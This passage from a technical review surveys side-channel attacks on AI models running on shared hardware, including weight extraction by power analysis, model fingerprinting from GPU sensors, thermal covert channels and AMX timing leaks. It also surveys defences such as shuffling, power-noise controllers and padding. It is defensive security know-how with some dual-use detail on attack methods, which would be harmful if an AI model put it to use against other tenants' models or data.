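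The overhead depends on the size of the buffer and on how the processor handles branches and memory. On a small neural network that combined all the common layer types, the slowdown ranged from 0.39% to 9.91% with a buffer of 2 instructions, and from 3.88% to 25.83% with a buffer of 4. One version with a buffer of 4 slowed six full-size image-recognition models by 9% to 13%. The whole test system needed 14% to 33% more logic circuitry with a buffer of 2, and 23% to 36% more with a buffer of 4.

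Narkthong and colleagues attacked only the version of ShuffleV with a buffer of 4. They placed an electromagnetic probe near the chip while it multiplied five inputs by five secret weights and added the products. For comparison, they also attacked Ibex, the open-source processor they built ShuffleV on, and a secure mode of Ibex that inserts dummy instructions but doesn't shuffle.

| Processor | Slowdown | Traces needed to recover the weights |
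|---|---|---|
| Ibex, no protection | none | 150 to 670 |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000 to 37,000 |
| ShuffleV, buffer of 4 | 13.7% | 45,000 to 130,000 for weights 1 to 4, each narrowed to five candidates; weight 5 not recovered with 1 million |
| ShuffleV, buffer of 4, with dummy instructions | 41.8% | No weight recovered with 1 million |

At this buffer size, shuffling protected better than dummy instructions alone and added less than half as much time. The gain with a buffer of 2 has not been measured, but it is probably smaller because the processor never has more than two instructions to choose from.

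A buffer of 4 often gives the processor fewer than four instructions to choose from. In the basic design, only one instruction was ready in 29% of clock cycles, which left nothing to shuffle, and all four were ready in only 8%. Better handling of memory, jumps and branches cut the first share to 8% and raised the second to 28%. The important multiplications moved by at most about 20 cycles in either direction, so an attacker could sum over a fairly short window. Narkthong and colleagues used correlation attacks, but an attacker who trained on a copy of the device might do better.

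Chen and colleagues built a processor, PARADISE, that randomly delays instructions within their slack, the time an early result has to wait for a later one. If an addition needs two values and the first is ready 8 cycles before the second, the processor can delay the first by up to 8 cycles without holding up the addition. PARADISE records this slack in small tables, and the next time the same instruction runs, it delays the instruction by a random time between zero and the recorded slack. This made programs run about 3.7% slower and increased power use by 1.1% and area by 0.7%.

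The team also tested a simpler processor that inserted random delays without regard to slack, tuned to run about as fast as PARADISE. An attacker who correlated one moment at a time needed about 21 times as many traces to break PARADISE as to break the simpler design. For an attacker who summed over a window, the difference was only about 6%, so using slack gave almost no advantage. Using slack did help against an attacker who had trained on a copy, where the simpler design matched PARADISE only when it inserted delays four times as often, which would make it slower.

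### Chips that do many calculations at once

All these designs are for processors that do roughly one multiplication at a time. The chips that run AI models in the cloud do thousands at once, and simultaneous operations have no order to shuffle.

Running computations in parallel provides some protection by itself. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied a circuit in which several units multiply the same input by different weights, as if neurons A to D ran at the same time. An attacker who measures the whole chip sees only the units' combined power. In noise-free simulations, correlation power analysis stopped working at about 15 parallel units. On a real programmable chip, it failed at eight, even with 100,000 traces.

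More traces would not necessarily help. All the units process the same input, so their power draws rise and fall together, and a wrong candidate for A's weight may match the combined power better than the right one. Averaging more traces would then make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. If the units process different inputs, their power draws are independent, and averaging can remove them like ordinary noise. The limit of 15 therefore applies to circuits whose units share an input, and it may not hold for systolic arrays, the grids of multipliers in many AI accelerators, where data pass from one unit to the next. An earlier team extracted weights from a systolic array of nine units by attacking them one after another.

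Brosch and colleagues conclude that shuffling suits small accelerators that do fewer than 15 calculations at once. They say the number of measurements an attacker needs rises quadratically with shuffling, which agrees with the averaging law rather than the factorial growth behind BlackJack's estimate of "centuries". For larger accelerators, they consider extra protection worthwhile mainly against local probes, which pick up signals from only a few units and so avoid most of the noise from parallel calculations.

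Cloud software could still shuffle larger pieces of work. GPU programs divide a big matrix multiplication into blocks, and a provider could run these in a random order. But BlackJack's overhead is low partly because the M0+ has no cache, so every memory access takes the same time. GPU programs rely on caches and usually arrange their blocks so that neighbouring ones reuse the same data. A random order would lose some of that benefit, and no one has measured how much on a data-centre GPU.

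Shuffling also does little against the attackers a cloud customer is most likely to face. A GPU's built-in power sensor is so slow that one reading can cover a whole pass through the model. Reordering the work inside a layer hardly changes the layer's total energy or running time, so a tenant who reads the sensor, or a remote user who times responses, learns about as much as without shuffling. For the company with a private model on a rented GPU, shuffling would mainly hinder an attacker with a fast probe next to the chip.

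### Rounding and reproducibility

Computers store most neural-network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

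Shuffling the products within a neuron can cause differences of this kind, usually only in the last digit, but shuffling the neurons doesn't if the chip still adds each neuron's products in the usual order. In the earlier example, D's output is exactly 1 whether the chip computes D first or last.

These differences rarely affect a model's accuracy, but they can make its answers hard to reproduce. If a language model always chooses the most probable next token and two candidates are almost tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and every later token depends on that choice. A company that has to repeat a result exactly, for instance to investigate a complaint, could shuffle only the neurons and accept fewer possible positions for each multiplication.

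Shuffling doesn't change integer sums, which are exact in any order as long as the total fits in the register. Ganesan and colleagues report that shuffling doesn't affect accuracy, but their networks used fixed-point numbers, which a chip adds as integers. The circuit that Brosch and colleagues studied also used integers. Many cloud models use floating-point numbers, so shuffling could make their results vary slightly from run to run.

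### Varying the compiled model

Shuffling inside a layer leaves the model's architecture exposed, but changing how a compiler translates the model can partly disguise it. A compiler turns each layer into GPU programs called kernels and chooses a schedule, which sets how the loops are divided and ordered and which layers are combined. Kernels with different schedules can compute the same layer but read and write memory differently.

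*Compilation as a Defense* (Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) tested this against DeepSniffer, an attack that infers a model's layers from measurements such as cache reads and writes. The researchers used TVM, an open-source compiler that tries many variants to find fast schedules. Mindgard, a security company where one of them works, gives the details in *Compilation as defense*. They scored how closely DeepSniffer's reconstruction matched the real architecture, from 0 to 1. After 500 search trials, the score fell from 0.168 to 0.101 for the image model DenseNet121 and from 0.222 to 0.126 for YoloV4, reductions of about 40% and 43%.

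The search took about 83 GPU hours for all four models. The company would run it once per deployment rather than on every request, and the resulting models ran faster, so the computing time saved could make up for the search. But the attack was already weak before the defence, with scores no higher than 0.222 for these two models. The results for RoBERTa, the only language model, didn't follow the same pattern, partly because DeepSniffer had never learned to recognise its operations. The study therefore provides little evidence about the large language models that many cloud customers run.

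Unlike run-time shuffling, a compiled schedule also stays the same on every run, so an attacker's traces remain aligned and averaging them works as well as before. The new schedule confuses an attack trained on the usual kernels, but an adaptive attacker can compile known models with the same tool, record them and retrain. Mindgard suggests recompiling periodically, which would force the attacker to keep retraining but would also require repeating some of the search.

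Later work tries to choose schedules for security as well as speed. *CVS* (2026), a work-in-progress paper on chips for small devices, proposes a score for how confusing a compiled model's memory traffic looks over time. Using the score to guide TVM and NVIDIA's compiler TensorRT raised the attack's error rate by 24% compared with the default settings and added less than 5% to response time.

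## Adding noise to power draw and temperature

Shuffling hardly affects the readings from a chip's own power and temperature sensors. A defender who wants to hide those signals can change how much power the chip draws, or change only the number the sensor reports.

### What the built-in sensors reveal

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a slow sensor can reveal about a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The researchers ran eight published language models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and read its power and temperature with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which needs no administrator rights. Each trace covered 120 seconds of one model running repeatedly, with seven readings a second, or about 840 each of power and temperature. They recorded 100 traces of each model, trained a neural network on 80% of the traces and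 tested it on the rest.

The network identified the model's family (such as T5, a family of text models from Google) with 89% accuracy on average. Four of the eight models are T5 models, so always guessing T5 would have been right 50% of the time. Other networks distinguished the T5 models from one another, and the two Meta models from each other, without error. The models range from 12 to 64 total layers, which probably made them easier to tell apart, because bigger models drew more power and warmed the chip faster.

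Other work on the GPU made little difference. When the team multiplied large matrices alongside the model, average accuracy for the family was still about 89%, and it fell only slightly with three or four jobs running at once. Ordinary background load does little to hide the model because a steady job adds a nearly constant amount to every reading, which shifts the trace up without changing its shape.

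The test was easier than an attack in a real cloud. The team let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, while a busy cloud GPU would already be warm. The target was always one of the models the network had trained on, so an attacker could at best match a company's private model to the nearest known design. The target also ran without a break, while the load on a real service varies with user requests. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attacker in a separate virtual machine but report no readings taken from one. The experiment shows that the sensor readings contain the information, but whether another tenant can get them depends on the provider.

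Readings from a chip's built-in sensors also vary with the data it processes. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran simple bit-shifting programs on an NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. Its power and temperature rose with the number of bits that changed at each step, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91, while its clock stayed at about 1.9 GHz. An AMD card that had reached its 100-watt power limit instead slowed its clock as more bits changed. This makes the same work take longer, so an attacker who can't read any sensor may still see the effect as a delay. These programs repeated one operation for many seconds across the whole GPU, which gives a far cleaner signal than a language model would.

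### Random extra work

The simplest way to add noise to power draw is to run dummy circuits or dummy work. On a GPU, a cloud provider can run kernels that multiply matrices and throw away the results.

Random changes to the power draw average out over a long trace. Suppose the provider randomly changes the dummy load before each of the 840 power readings, with a standard deviation of 20 W. The noise in the average over the whole trace then has a standard deviation of only 20/√840, or about 0.7 W. That would barely hinder an attacker trying to distinguish two models whose average power differs by 5 W.

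Slower noise is harder to average out. If the provider keeps each dummy load for 10 seconds, a 120-second trace contains only 12 independent values, and its average varies by about 5.8 W. To get back to 0.7 W, the attacker has to record for 2 hours and 20 minutes. The dummy work uses the same average power as it does with faster noise.

Another weakness of dummy work is that it can only add power. A dummy load spread evenly between 0 and 70 W has a standard deviation of about 20 W. But if the job draws steady power and the dummy load changes before every reading, the lowest of 840 readings will almost certainly be within 1 W of the job's own draw. To prevent this, a defender needs a way to lower the power as well as raise it.

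Dummy work can also turn a power leak into a timing leak. If the extra load pushes a GPU to its power limit, the GPU slows down, and the results from the AMD card suggest that how much it slows would depend on the data. Taneja and colleagues propose running chips well below their power and heat limits so they never have to slow down. That leaves less power for real work and noise.

Some designers use a model of the attacker's classifier to compute the extra power to draw, but controlling the total power the attacker sees is a more general remedy.

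### Making power follow a random target

*Maya*, by Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, presents a defence of this kind built for ordinary processors. The software draws a random target and keeps adjusting the machine so that its measured power follows the target. If power followed the target exactly, the readings would depend only on the random numbers, and averaging more readings would reveal nothing about the job.

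The software repeats a cycle every 20 milliseconds, starting by measuring the processor's power draw. Intel processors have counters that track the energy they have used, and dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them gives the average power.

The software then works out the target power for that moment, *t*:

$$r_t = \text{offset} + a\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{p}\right) + \text{noise}_t$$

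The offset sets the general level, and the sine wave rises and falls by *a* with period *p*. The noise comes from a normal distribution. The software draws new values for all these settings at random intervals of 0.12 to 2.4 seconds. Loops in a program make its power draw rise and fall regularly, and an attacker who analyses the trace by frequency can still see that pattern through plain random noise. The sine wave adds false regular patterns.

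A simple controller can miss the target because the program's power draw changes before the dummy work starts. Suppose the target is 25 W and the program draws 12 W, so the controller adds 13 W of dummy work. By the time that work starts, the program draws 16 W, for a total of 29 W. The controller then adds 9 W, but the program rises to 20 W and the total is 29 W again. Next it adds 5 W, the program drops back to 12 W, and the total falls to 17 W. The errors of +4, +4 and −8 W equal the changes in the program's own power, so an attacker could read the program's activity from them.

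Maya's controller reduces these errors by using a memory of what happened before:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e_t \qquad\qquad u_t = C\,x_t + D\,e_t$$

Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is the gap between the target and the measured power, *x<sub>t</sub>* is a list of 11 numbers that summarises earlier gaps, and *u<sub>t</sub>* holds the machine's new settings. To find the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, the team ran four training programs, varied the settings and recorded how the power changed. Each update takes about 200 arithmetic operations and less than a microsecond.

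The controller has three settings. It can change the processor's voltage and clock speed together, force the processor to idle for up to 48% of the time, or run a "balloon" program that does pointless arithmetic at an adjustable rate. The first two can lower power draw, which dummy work alone can't do.

Pothukuchi and colleagues tested Maya against adaptive attackers, who trained neural networks on traces recorded with Maya switched on. The attackers tried to identify which of 11 programs was running, which of 4 videos the machine was encoding, and which of 7 web pages a user was visiting. For the web pages, the team measured power at the wall socket instead of reading the processor's counters. They compared Maya with plain noise, which changed the same three settings at random, and with a version of Maya that aimed for constant power.

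| | Plain noise | Constant power | Maya, random target | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program identified | 94% | 62% | 14% | 9% |
| Video identified | 72% | 90% | 24% | 25% |
| Web page identified | 51% | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Average power, compared with no defence | −31% | −11% | −29% | |
| Run time, compared with no defence | +127% | +124% | +47% | |

Plain noise protected poorly and more than doubled the run time. Holding power constant failed because the controller can react only after the program's power draw has changed, so each change leaves a brief spike. On the videos, this did worse than plain noise because the spikes stood out against an otherwise flat trace.

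The 14% for Maya in the first row is probably not a leak. The team trained another network on the random targets alone, which contain no information about the programs, and it still scored 12%. The attacker also gained little by sampling up to ten times as often as the controller, because the patterns that distinguish these programs last much longer than 20 milliseconds.

Maya makes the machine spend more time idle or at low clock speeds, which lowers average power but makes programs take longer. Multiplying average power by run time gives a rough figure for energy. By that measure, Maya uses about 4% more energy than an unprotected machine, plain noise about 57% more, and constant power about twice as much. Maya's 47% longer run time would matter more to a cloud customer than the extra energy, because customers pay for rented hardware by the hour.

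The constant-power results also show why a defender should test against an attacker who retrains. In an earlier version of the work, Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2019) had attackers try to identify which of eight programs was running. A network trained on nearly undefended traces was right 92% of the time on similar traces, but its accuracy fell to 12%, about the same as guessing, when the machine aimed for constant power. After retraining on constant-power traces, it was right 67% of the time.

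Maya has not been shown to work on a GPU, although GPUs can also change clock speed, sit idle and run dummy kernels. The built-in GPU sensor refreshes about 10 times a second, while Maya takes 50 readings a second, so a controller that relied on that sensor would notice changes later. An attacker with a meter on the supply cable could measure each change in power draw before the controller corrected it. Pothukuchi and colleagues limit their claims to attacks on a scale of milliseconds or longer. They say that defending against a fast probe would require a hardware controller that responds in about 10 nanoseconds.

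### Why fast noise doesn't hide heat

A chip stores heat and loses it gradually. In the simplest model, its temperature *T* above the surroundings follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - \frac{T}{R}$$

where *P* is the power, *C* is the energy needed to warm the chip by one degree, and *R* is the number of degrees that each sustained watt eventually adds. After a sudden change in power, the temperature covers about 63% of the distance to its new level within one time constant, *τ* = *RC*.

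If the power swings up and down *f* times a second, the temperature swings as well, but by less than it would if each change in power lasted. The fraction that remains is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}$$

Engineers call this a low-pass filter, because slow changes get through and fast ones mostly don't.

Suppose the time constant is 6 seconds. The processor core that Masti and colleagues measured took 11 seconds to lose its last 3 °C, which is consistent with a time constant of about 6 seconds for the slow part of its cooling. Suppose also that a defender makes the power swing by 50 W either side of its average, and that a lasting 50 W change would shift the temperature by 5 °C.

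| Time for one full swing | Fraction that remains | Swing in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.3% | ±0.01 °C |
| 1 second | 2.7% | ±0.13 °C |
| 10 seconds | 26% | ±1.3 °C |
| 100 seconds | 94% | ±4.7 °C |

A sensor that reports whole degrees would hardly register the temperature changes in the first two rows. To swing the temperature by 1 °C ten times a second, the defender would have to swing the power by almost 3,800 W, several times what a GPU can draw.

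Real chips have more than one time constant. The same core warmed by 5 °C in its first 25 milliseconds, so a sensor next to the busy circuits can respond quickly, before the slower warming begins. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, noise would keep 85% of its effect on temperature if it swung ten times a second, but only 2% at a thousand times a second.

The filter smooths out the job's own fast changes too. An attacker who reads only the temperature can't follow individual layers of a model, but can tell how hard the chip has worked over the last several seconds. To hide that, the defender has to change the average power over several seconds, by burning extra watts or by moving real work around. Maya should hide the workload from temperature readings because its power targets have the same average whatever program is running, so the temperature should settle at about the same level.

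Gu, Stow and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal-aware 3D Design for Side-channel Information Leakage*, simulated a defence that works on temperature directly. The design places small heat-producing circuits among stacked layers of silicon. When part of the processor cools below a threshold, the circuits warm it, which fills in the dips in the temperature trace. The paper cites nothing later than 2016, so it reflects older chips.

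With the lowest threshold, the circuits used 3.8% of the system's power, and the temperature still had an average correlation of 0.39 with the processor's activity. With enough heat to level the trace completely, they used 5.7% and the correlation fell to about zero. Between these settings, adding a little heat sometimes raised the correlation, because filling the dips leaves the peaks, which in some programs follow the activity more closely than the dips do.

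Those percentages may be much too low for a GPU that serves requests, because its power draw varies more. Suppose a GPU is busy half the time and draws 300 W when busy and 80 W when idle, for an average of 190 W. To hold the temperature at the busy level, the provider has to keep the GPU at 300 W all the time, which takes 58% more electricity. The provider could fill the idle periods with useful low-priority jobs instead of dummy work, but it would always need enough of these jobs ready.

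### Heat left behind for the next tenant

Heat lingers in a chip, so it can carry information between customers who use the chip at different times. Researchers usually demonstrate this with a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass a message that the system's rules forbid. The sender heats the chip to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, and the receiver reads the temperature.

Masti and colleagues used heat to send up to 12.5 bits a second between two programs that took turns on one processor core every 10 milliseconds. They sent 0.33 bits a second between neighbouring cores, where the heat had to travel from one core to the other. Both figures are upper limits, because nothing else was running on those cores.

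Cloud customers have also passed messages using heat. In *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs*, Tian and Szefer used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rewire. One user heated the chip and left, and the next user measured the remaining heat. According to the survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), the demonstration took place at the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

*Security Evaluation of Thermal Covert-channels on SmartSSDs* (Trochatos, Etim and Szefer, 2023) repeated the idea on a public cloud, using storage drives that contain an FPGA. The sender ran a drive hard for five minutes and released it, and the receiver then rented the same drive and measured its temperature. Accuracy was highest in the first four or five minutes after heating stopped, but a well-heated drive took at least 10 minutes to cool completely.

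The reported rates between two users are only 0.0013 to 0.0022 bits a second. At the higher rate, a 128-bit encryption key would take more than 16 hours to send. That leaves out the 15 minutes the team waited between bits for the drive to cool. With that wait, sending the key through a single drive would take about two days. A sender with 128 drives could send one bit on each and finish in about eight minutes, but both users would have to get the same 128 drives.

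Covert channels are a minor worry for a company that only wants to keep its model secret. They need a cooperating sender, so they matter mainly if hostile software is already inside the company's system and is sending out something short, such as a key. Without a sender, the next tenant learns roughly how hard the chip has been working. Masti and colleagues tried to recognise an encryption program from the temperature of a neighbouring core. Their test recognised it in 70% of comparisons but also gave a false alarm in 28% of comparisons with other programs, an advantage of about 0.42.

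A provider can stop most of this by leaving a device idle between customers. In the simple model, an extra 10 °C falls to half a degree after three time constants. A 10-minute gap would leave a device idle about 14% of the time if every customer rented it for an hour, but less than 1% if every customer rented it for a day. Gaps don't help when jobs take turns on the same GPU many times a second, because the chip can't cool between turns.

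The provider could also heat every device to the same temperature before handing it over, so that a 0 and a 1 look alike. This may be quicker than cooling, but it uses power, and the heat needs time to spread through the whole device.

Controlling where tenants are placed is often cheaper than either. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) points out that the sender and receiver have to get the same FPGA. If a provider assigns 1,000 identical devices at random, a receiver has one chance in 1,000 of getting the right one on each try. On a processor, the provider can leave empty cores between tenants, though it earns nothing from those cores. Masti and colleagues found that a receiver three cores away could not read a message sent at one bit every 1.5 seconds, but they expect that a slower message would get through.

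### Changing the reading instead of the power

A provider or chip maker can add noise to the power readings that software gets without changing the real power draw. Intel did this with its energy counters after researchers used them to recover encryption keys in an attack called PLATYPUS. Its filter adds randomness to the reported energy, which makes it harder to tell which data an instruction is processing. The chip does no extra work, so programs run as fast as before and use no more electricity.

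The noise still averages out, and the provider can't easily prevent that because energy accounts have to be accurate over an hour or a day. An attacker who wants a model's average power needs the same long-run figure. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 W on each reading would hide a difference of a fraction of a watt between two pieces of data for quite a while, but over 840 readings it would do little to hide which of eight models was running.

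If the sensor refreshes ten times a second but the software adds new noise to every reading it returns, an attacker can request a hundred readings between refreshes and average out the noise. The software should draw the noise once per refresh and give everyone the same noisy reading until the next refresh. Adding noise can also interfere with a defence like Maya, which needs accurate readings to follow its target. A provider that uses both defences has to keep the exact readings for the controller and give tenants the noisy ones.

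Rounding protects less than it appears to, because an attacker can average many readings. Suppose the sensor reports power in steps of 25 W and a model draws 110 W on average. If the power never changed, every reading would be 100 W. But if it fluctuates by about the size of a step, some readings are 100 W and others 125 W, and their average is close to 110 W. Refreshing the sensor less often is more effective, since one reading a minute would give an attacker two readings instead of the 840 in the Energon experiment. But if each reading is a true average over its minute, it may still be enough to tell a small model from a large one.

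If tenants can't see these readings, an attacker has nothing to average. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend letting only administrators see power and temperature, while tenants see how busy the GPU is, how much memory it uses, and a warning if it gets too hot. NVIDIA told them that providers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. The figures left visible to tenants would still reveal something, because how busy a GPU is also depends on the model it runs.

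However, Masti and colleagues note that a customer's operating system needs temperature readings to schedule work sensibly and to detect misbehaving programs. They add that fan speed and clock speed also reveal how hot a chip is. Customers can also build their own temperature sensor on an FPGA. Trochatos and colleagues made one from a loop of circuits that switches more slowly as it warms up, and it was only about 10% less accurate than the drive's official sensor.

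Restricting the sensors also doesn't stop a chip from slowing down when it reaches its limits. Taneja and colleagues used that effect from an ordinary web page, without access to sensors, to work out the colours of pixels that the browser was supposed to keep private. To check the cause, they fixed the clock speed, and the timing difference disappeared. The attack leaked only about 0.1 bits a second.

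These changes to the reading don't affect measurements taken from outside the chip. A technician with a meter on the supply cable still sees the real power, as does a host that reads the sensor before the filter is applied. A restricted sensor suits a company that worries only about other tenants, because it has almost no effect on speed or electricity use. If the company also worries about the host or people in the data centre, the chip's real power has to change.

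## Hiding timing differences inside shared chips

Chips save time and power by switching off idle circuits, skipping multiplications by zero, and letting one program use time that another leaves free. Each of these shortcuts makes the length of a job depend on the data or on what the chip did just before. Another tenant or a remote user may be able to measure these timing differences. A defender can add noise, make everything take the same amount of time, or turn the shortcut off.

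### A matrix unit that powers down

Recent Intel Xeon server processors have a matrix unit called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) in each core, so they can run AI models without a GPU. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that this unit shuts down in stages when no program uses it. A single multiplication instruction took about 50 clock cycles right after the unit had been used, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles (about 10 microseconds on their processor) after increasingly long pauses. The stages remained when the team fixed the clock speed, so this leak is separate from the slowdown of chips at their power limit.

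The delay can show which branch a model took. Suppose a model with 24 layers stops after layer 12 if its confidence score is already high enough. The attacker runs a program on the same core, and the operating system alternates between that program and the model. On each turn, the program times one matrix multiplication of its own. The multiplication is fast while the model is still working through its layers, because the unit stays on, and slow if the model has stopped early and the unit has powered down. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's answer or time its response.

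Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was one of them. On a small transformer of this kind, the team detected early exits without error and inferred membership in the training data with 81% accuracy. The attack correctly flagged 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of other inputs, an advantage of 0.62. Since exit detection was error-free, the mistakes probably come from the model, which is sometimes confident about unfamiliar text. Repeating the measurement would not correct them. If only one in a hundred candidate texts was in the training data, about 95% of the flagged texts would be false alarms.

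The team also attacked a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to one of several sub-networks called experts. Their model, trained on 784 sentences, had one expert with 24 layers and one with fewer. The attack always identified which expert was used when the smaller one had at least 8 fewer layers. Accuracy fell to 82% with 4 fewer layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, with 2 fewer. The experts in Mixtral, the published language model that the test imitated, are all the same size, so this attack probably could not tell them apart.

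### Why coarser timers and ordinary noise failed

Timer coarsening rounds the clock that programs can read, so they can't measure short delays. The Chrome browser, for example, rounds to 5 microseconds. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that hiding the matrix unit's delay would require rounding to 10 microseconds, 20,000 times coarser than the processor's own clock. They consider this unacceptable.

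Even a much coarser clock would only slow the attack. Suppose the clock ticks every 100 microseconds and the attacker starts each measurement at a random moment. A 10-microsecond delay then includes a tick one time in 10, but a 50-cycle multiplication includes one only about one time in 4,000. After 29 tries, the attacker has a 95% chance of seeing a tick if the unit was off, and less than 1% if it was on. An attacker without a usable clock can sometimes make one by running a second thread that increments a counter.

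The matrix unit can also magnify other delays that a coarse clock would hide. If the unit is about to power down, waiting slightly longer can push it into a slower stage. The team used this to turn a 200-cycle difference into one of about 11,000 cycles, or 5.5 microseconds. Web pages can't use the matrix unit, so for now this matters only for programs that run directly on the processor.

Random delays in the model's responses don't help against an attacker on the same core, because the attacker times their own instruction. Padding the shorter path with empty instructions, so that both paths take equally long, doesn't hide early exits either, because empty instructions don't use the matrix unit and it still powers down. On a small image classifier whose two paths took about the same time, the attack was 99.72% accurate at identifying which path ran.

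Noise can be more effective against a remote attacker, who can measure only the response time. On the team's network, response times varied with a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles. By the averaging law, an attacker would need about 24 readings to detect a 20,000-cycle difference, compared with 432,000 for the 150-cycle difference that an older Intel vector unit produces. To raise the 24 readings to a million, the service would have to add random delays with a standard deviation of about 3 milliseconds. That is negligible for a language model that takes seconds to answer, but a lot for a classifier that answers in a few milliseconds.

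### Keeping the unit in one state

Instead of adding noise, a provider can control when the unit powers down.

| Mitigation | Extra power | Extra run time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully on | Up to 12% | None | Stops the leak |
| Keep the unit fully off between operations | None | 35% | Stops the leak |
| Add dummy matrix operations | 8% to 12% | Not reported | Partial |
| Turn the unit off whenever the core switches programs | 2% to 12% | Under 2% to 30% | Stops the attacks on a model's branches from the same core, but not the remote or magnifying attacks |

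If the unit stays on, every multiplication takes about 50 cycles. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that keeping it on uses between 2.59% and 12.33% more power. In the GateBleed measurements, the whole processor drew 142.08 W with the unit on and 138.49 W with it fully off, a difference of 2.6%.

Keeping the unit off saves power, but every multiplication then has to wait for it to power up. If each multiplication took 20,000 cycles instead of 50, a model that uses the unit constantly would run hundreds of times slower, so the 35% figure probably comes from a program that used the unit only occasionally.

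Dummy operations keep the unit busy on a model's shorter path. Unlike empty instructions, they are real matrix multiplications with unused results. A compiler could add them automatically, but only at branches someone has identified as sensitive. This may be why the poster *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues) rates the protection as partial. A developer could also run every branch and discard the unneeded results, but a model that normally uses 2 of its 16 experts would then take up to eight times as long.

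Turning the unit off at each switch between programs ensures that the attacker's program always finds it in the same state. This added less than 2% to both power and run time when the core switched fewer than 10 times a second, but at 1,000 switches a second it added 11.6% to power and 30% to run time. One 10-microsecond wake-up per switch would explain only a 1% slowdown at that rate, so most of the 30% must have another cause. In a follow-up article on *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues recommend this option and expect it to use 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates. A remote attacker can still time the model's responses, because that attack doesn't require a switch between programs.

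Giving each tenant whole cores would also prevent attacks from the same core, since each core has its own matrix unit.

The team reported the leak to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. In June 2024 Lenovo released server firmware that removes the two slowest stages. This weakens the remote attack, but the faster stages remain, and according to the follow-up article, the membership and magnifying attacks still work locally. Other manufacturers' servers would need their own updates.

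### Skipping multiplications by zero

Neural networks produce many zeros because common activation functions replace negative numbers with zero. If a chip skips multiplications by zero, its running time depends on the number of zeros, which in turn depends on the input and the weights.

Dizani and colleagues found that Intel's matrix unit runs faster when the data contains more zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when no values were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. By timing a single-layer network on many random inputs, they worked out which of its 64 weights were zero. This took 50 minutes, and after 5 minutes only 60% of the answers were right. The timing difference was clearly measurable only when the unit had been idle, so keeping the unit on should stop this attack too.

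The number of zeros can also leak data that a service looks up for itself. Suppose an insurer sends a patient's ID to a medical service, which fetches the patient's private record, runs a model on it and returns only a yes or no. The record affects how many zeros the computation contains, so the insurer can infer something about the record from the response time. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hospital data by trying to determine which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attack was right about 61% of the time on two kinds of Intel hardware and 70% on an NVIDIA A100. With medical images of 11 organ classes, accuracy was only 25%. The attack's classifier also used the model's answer and the patient's non-sensitive details, so timing may not account for all of this accuracy.

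Asher and colleagues estimate that turning off zero-skipping would increase energy use per operation by up to 25% and double the running time. The energy figure comes from comparing a multiplication of all zeros, which uses 12 nanojoules, with one of all ones, which uses 15. Real data is a mixture, so the average increase would be smaller. The doubling also seems high for Intel's matrix unit, because Dizani and colleagues' figures imply a slowdown of at most 39%. In any case, zero-skipping is built into the hardware. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

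In one such defence, padding to a fixed time, the service holds every response until the slowest possible request would have finished. In the tests on hospital data, this added an average of 7.24% to the response time across the three kinds of hardware. The chip does no extra work while the service waits, so it uses little more than idle power.

### Random delay, padding or removal

Suppose a service takes 10 microseconds longer on one input than on another. A random delay of between 0 and 200 microseconds adds 100 microseconds on average. An attacker who averages the response times needs about 360 readings to tell the inputs apart with 95% accuracy. A quicker method is to look for a response too early to have come from the slower input. If the input is the faster one, 59 readings have a 95% chance of including such a response.

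Padding adds only 10 microseconds to the faster input and nothing to the slower one. If every response then takes the same time, the attacker learns nothing from any number of timing readings. Padding is therefore faster and safer than random delay when the slowest request takes only a little longer than the average one.

Holding every response until a fixed time has passed adds long delays when processing times vary widely, as they do for language models, whose answers may be one word or several pages. The service also has to know the longest possible processing time. If it sets the limit so that 1% of requests overrun, the late responses may still reveal something about their inputs.

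Padding a response also does not hide activity on the chip, so a tenant who shares the hardware may still detect when the real work stopped.

| Defence | Against a remote user who times responses | Against a tenant on the same chip | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Slows the attack | Little effect | Extra waiting on most requests |
| Padding to a fixed time | Stops the attack if no request overruns | Little effect | Every request takes as long as the slowest |
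| Removing the shortcut | Stops this leak | Stops this leak | More power or time whenever the chip is working |

Removing a shortcut closes only the leak it caused. For example, a matrix unit that never powers down could still run faster on data with more zeros.

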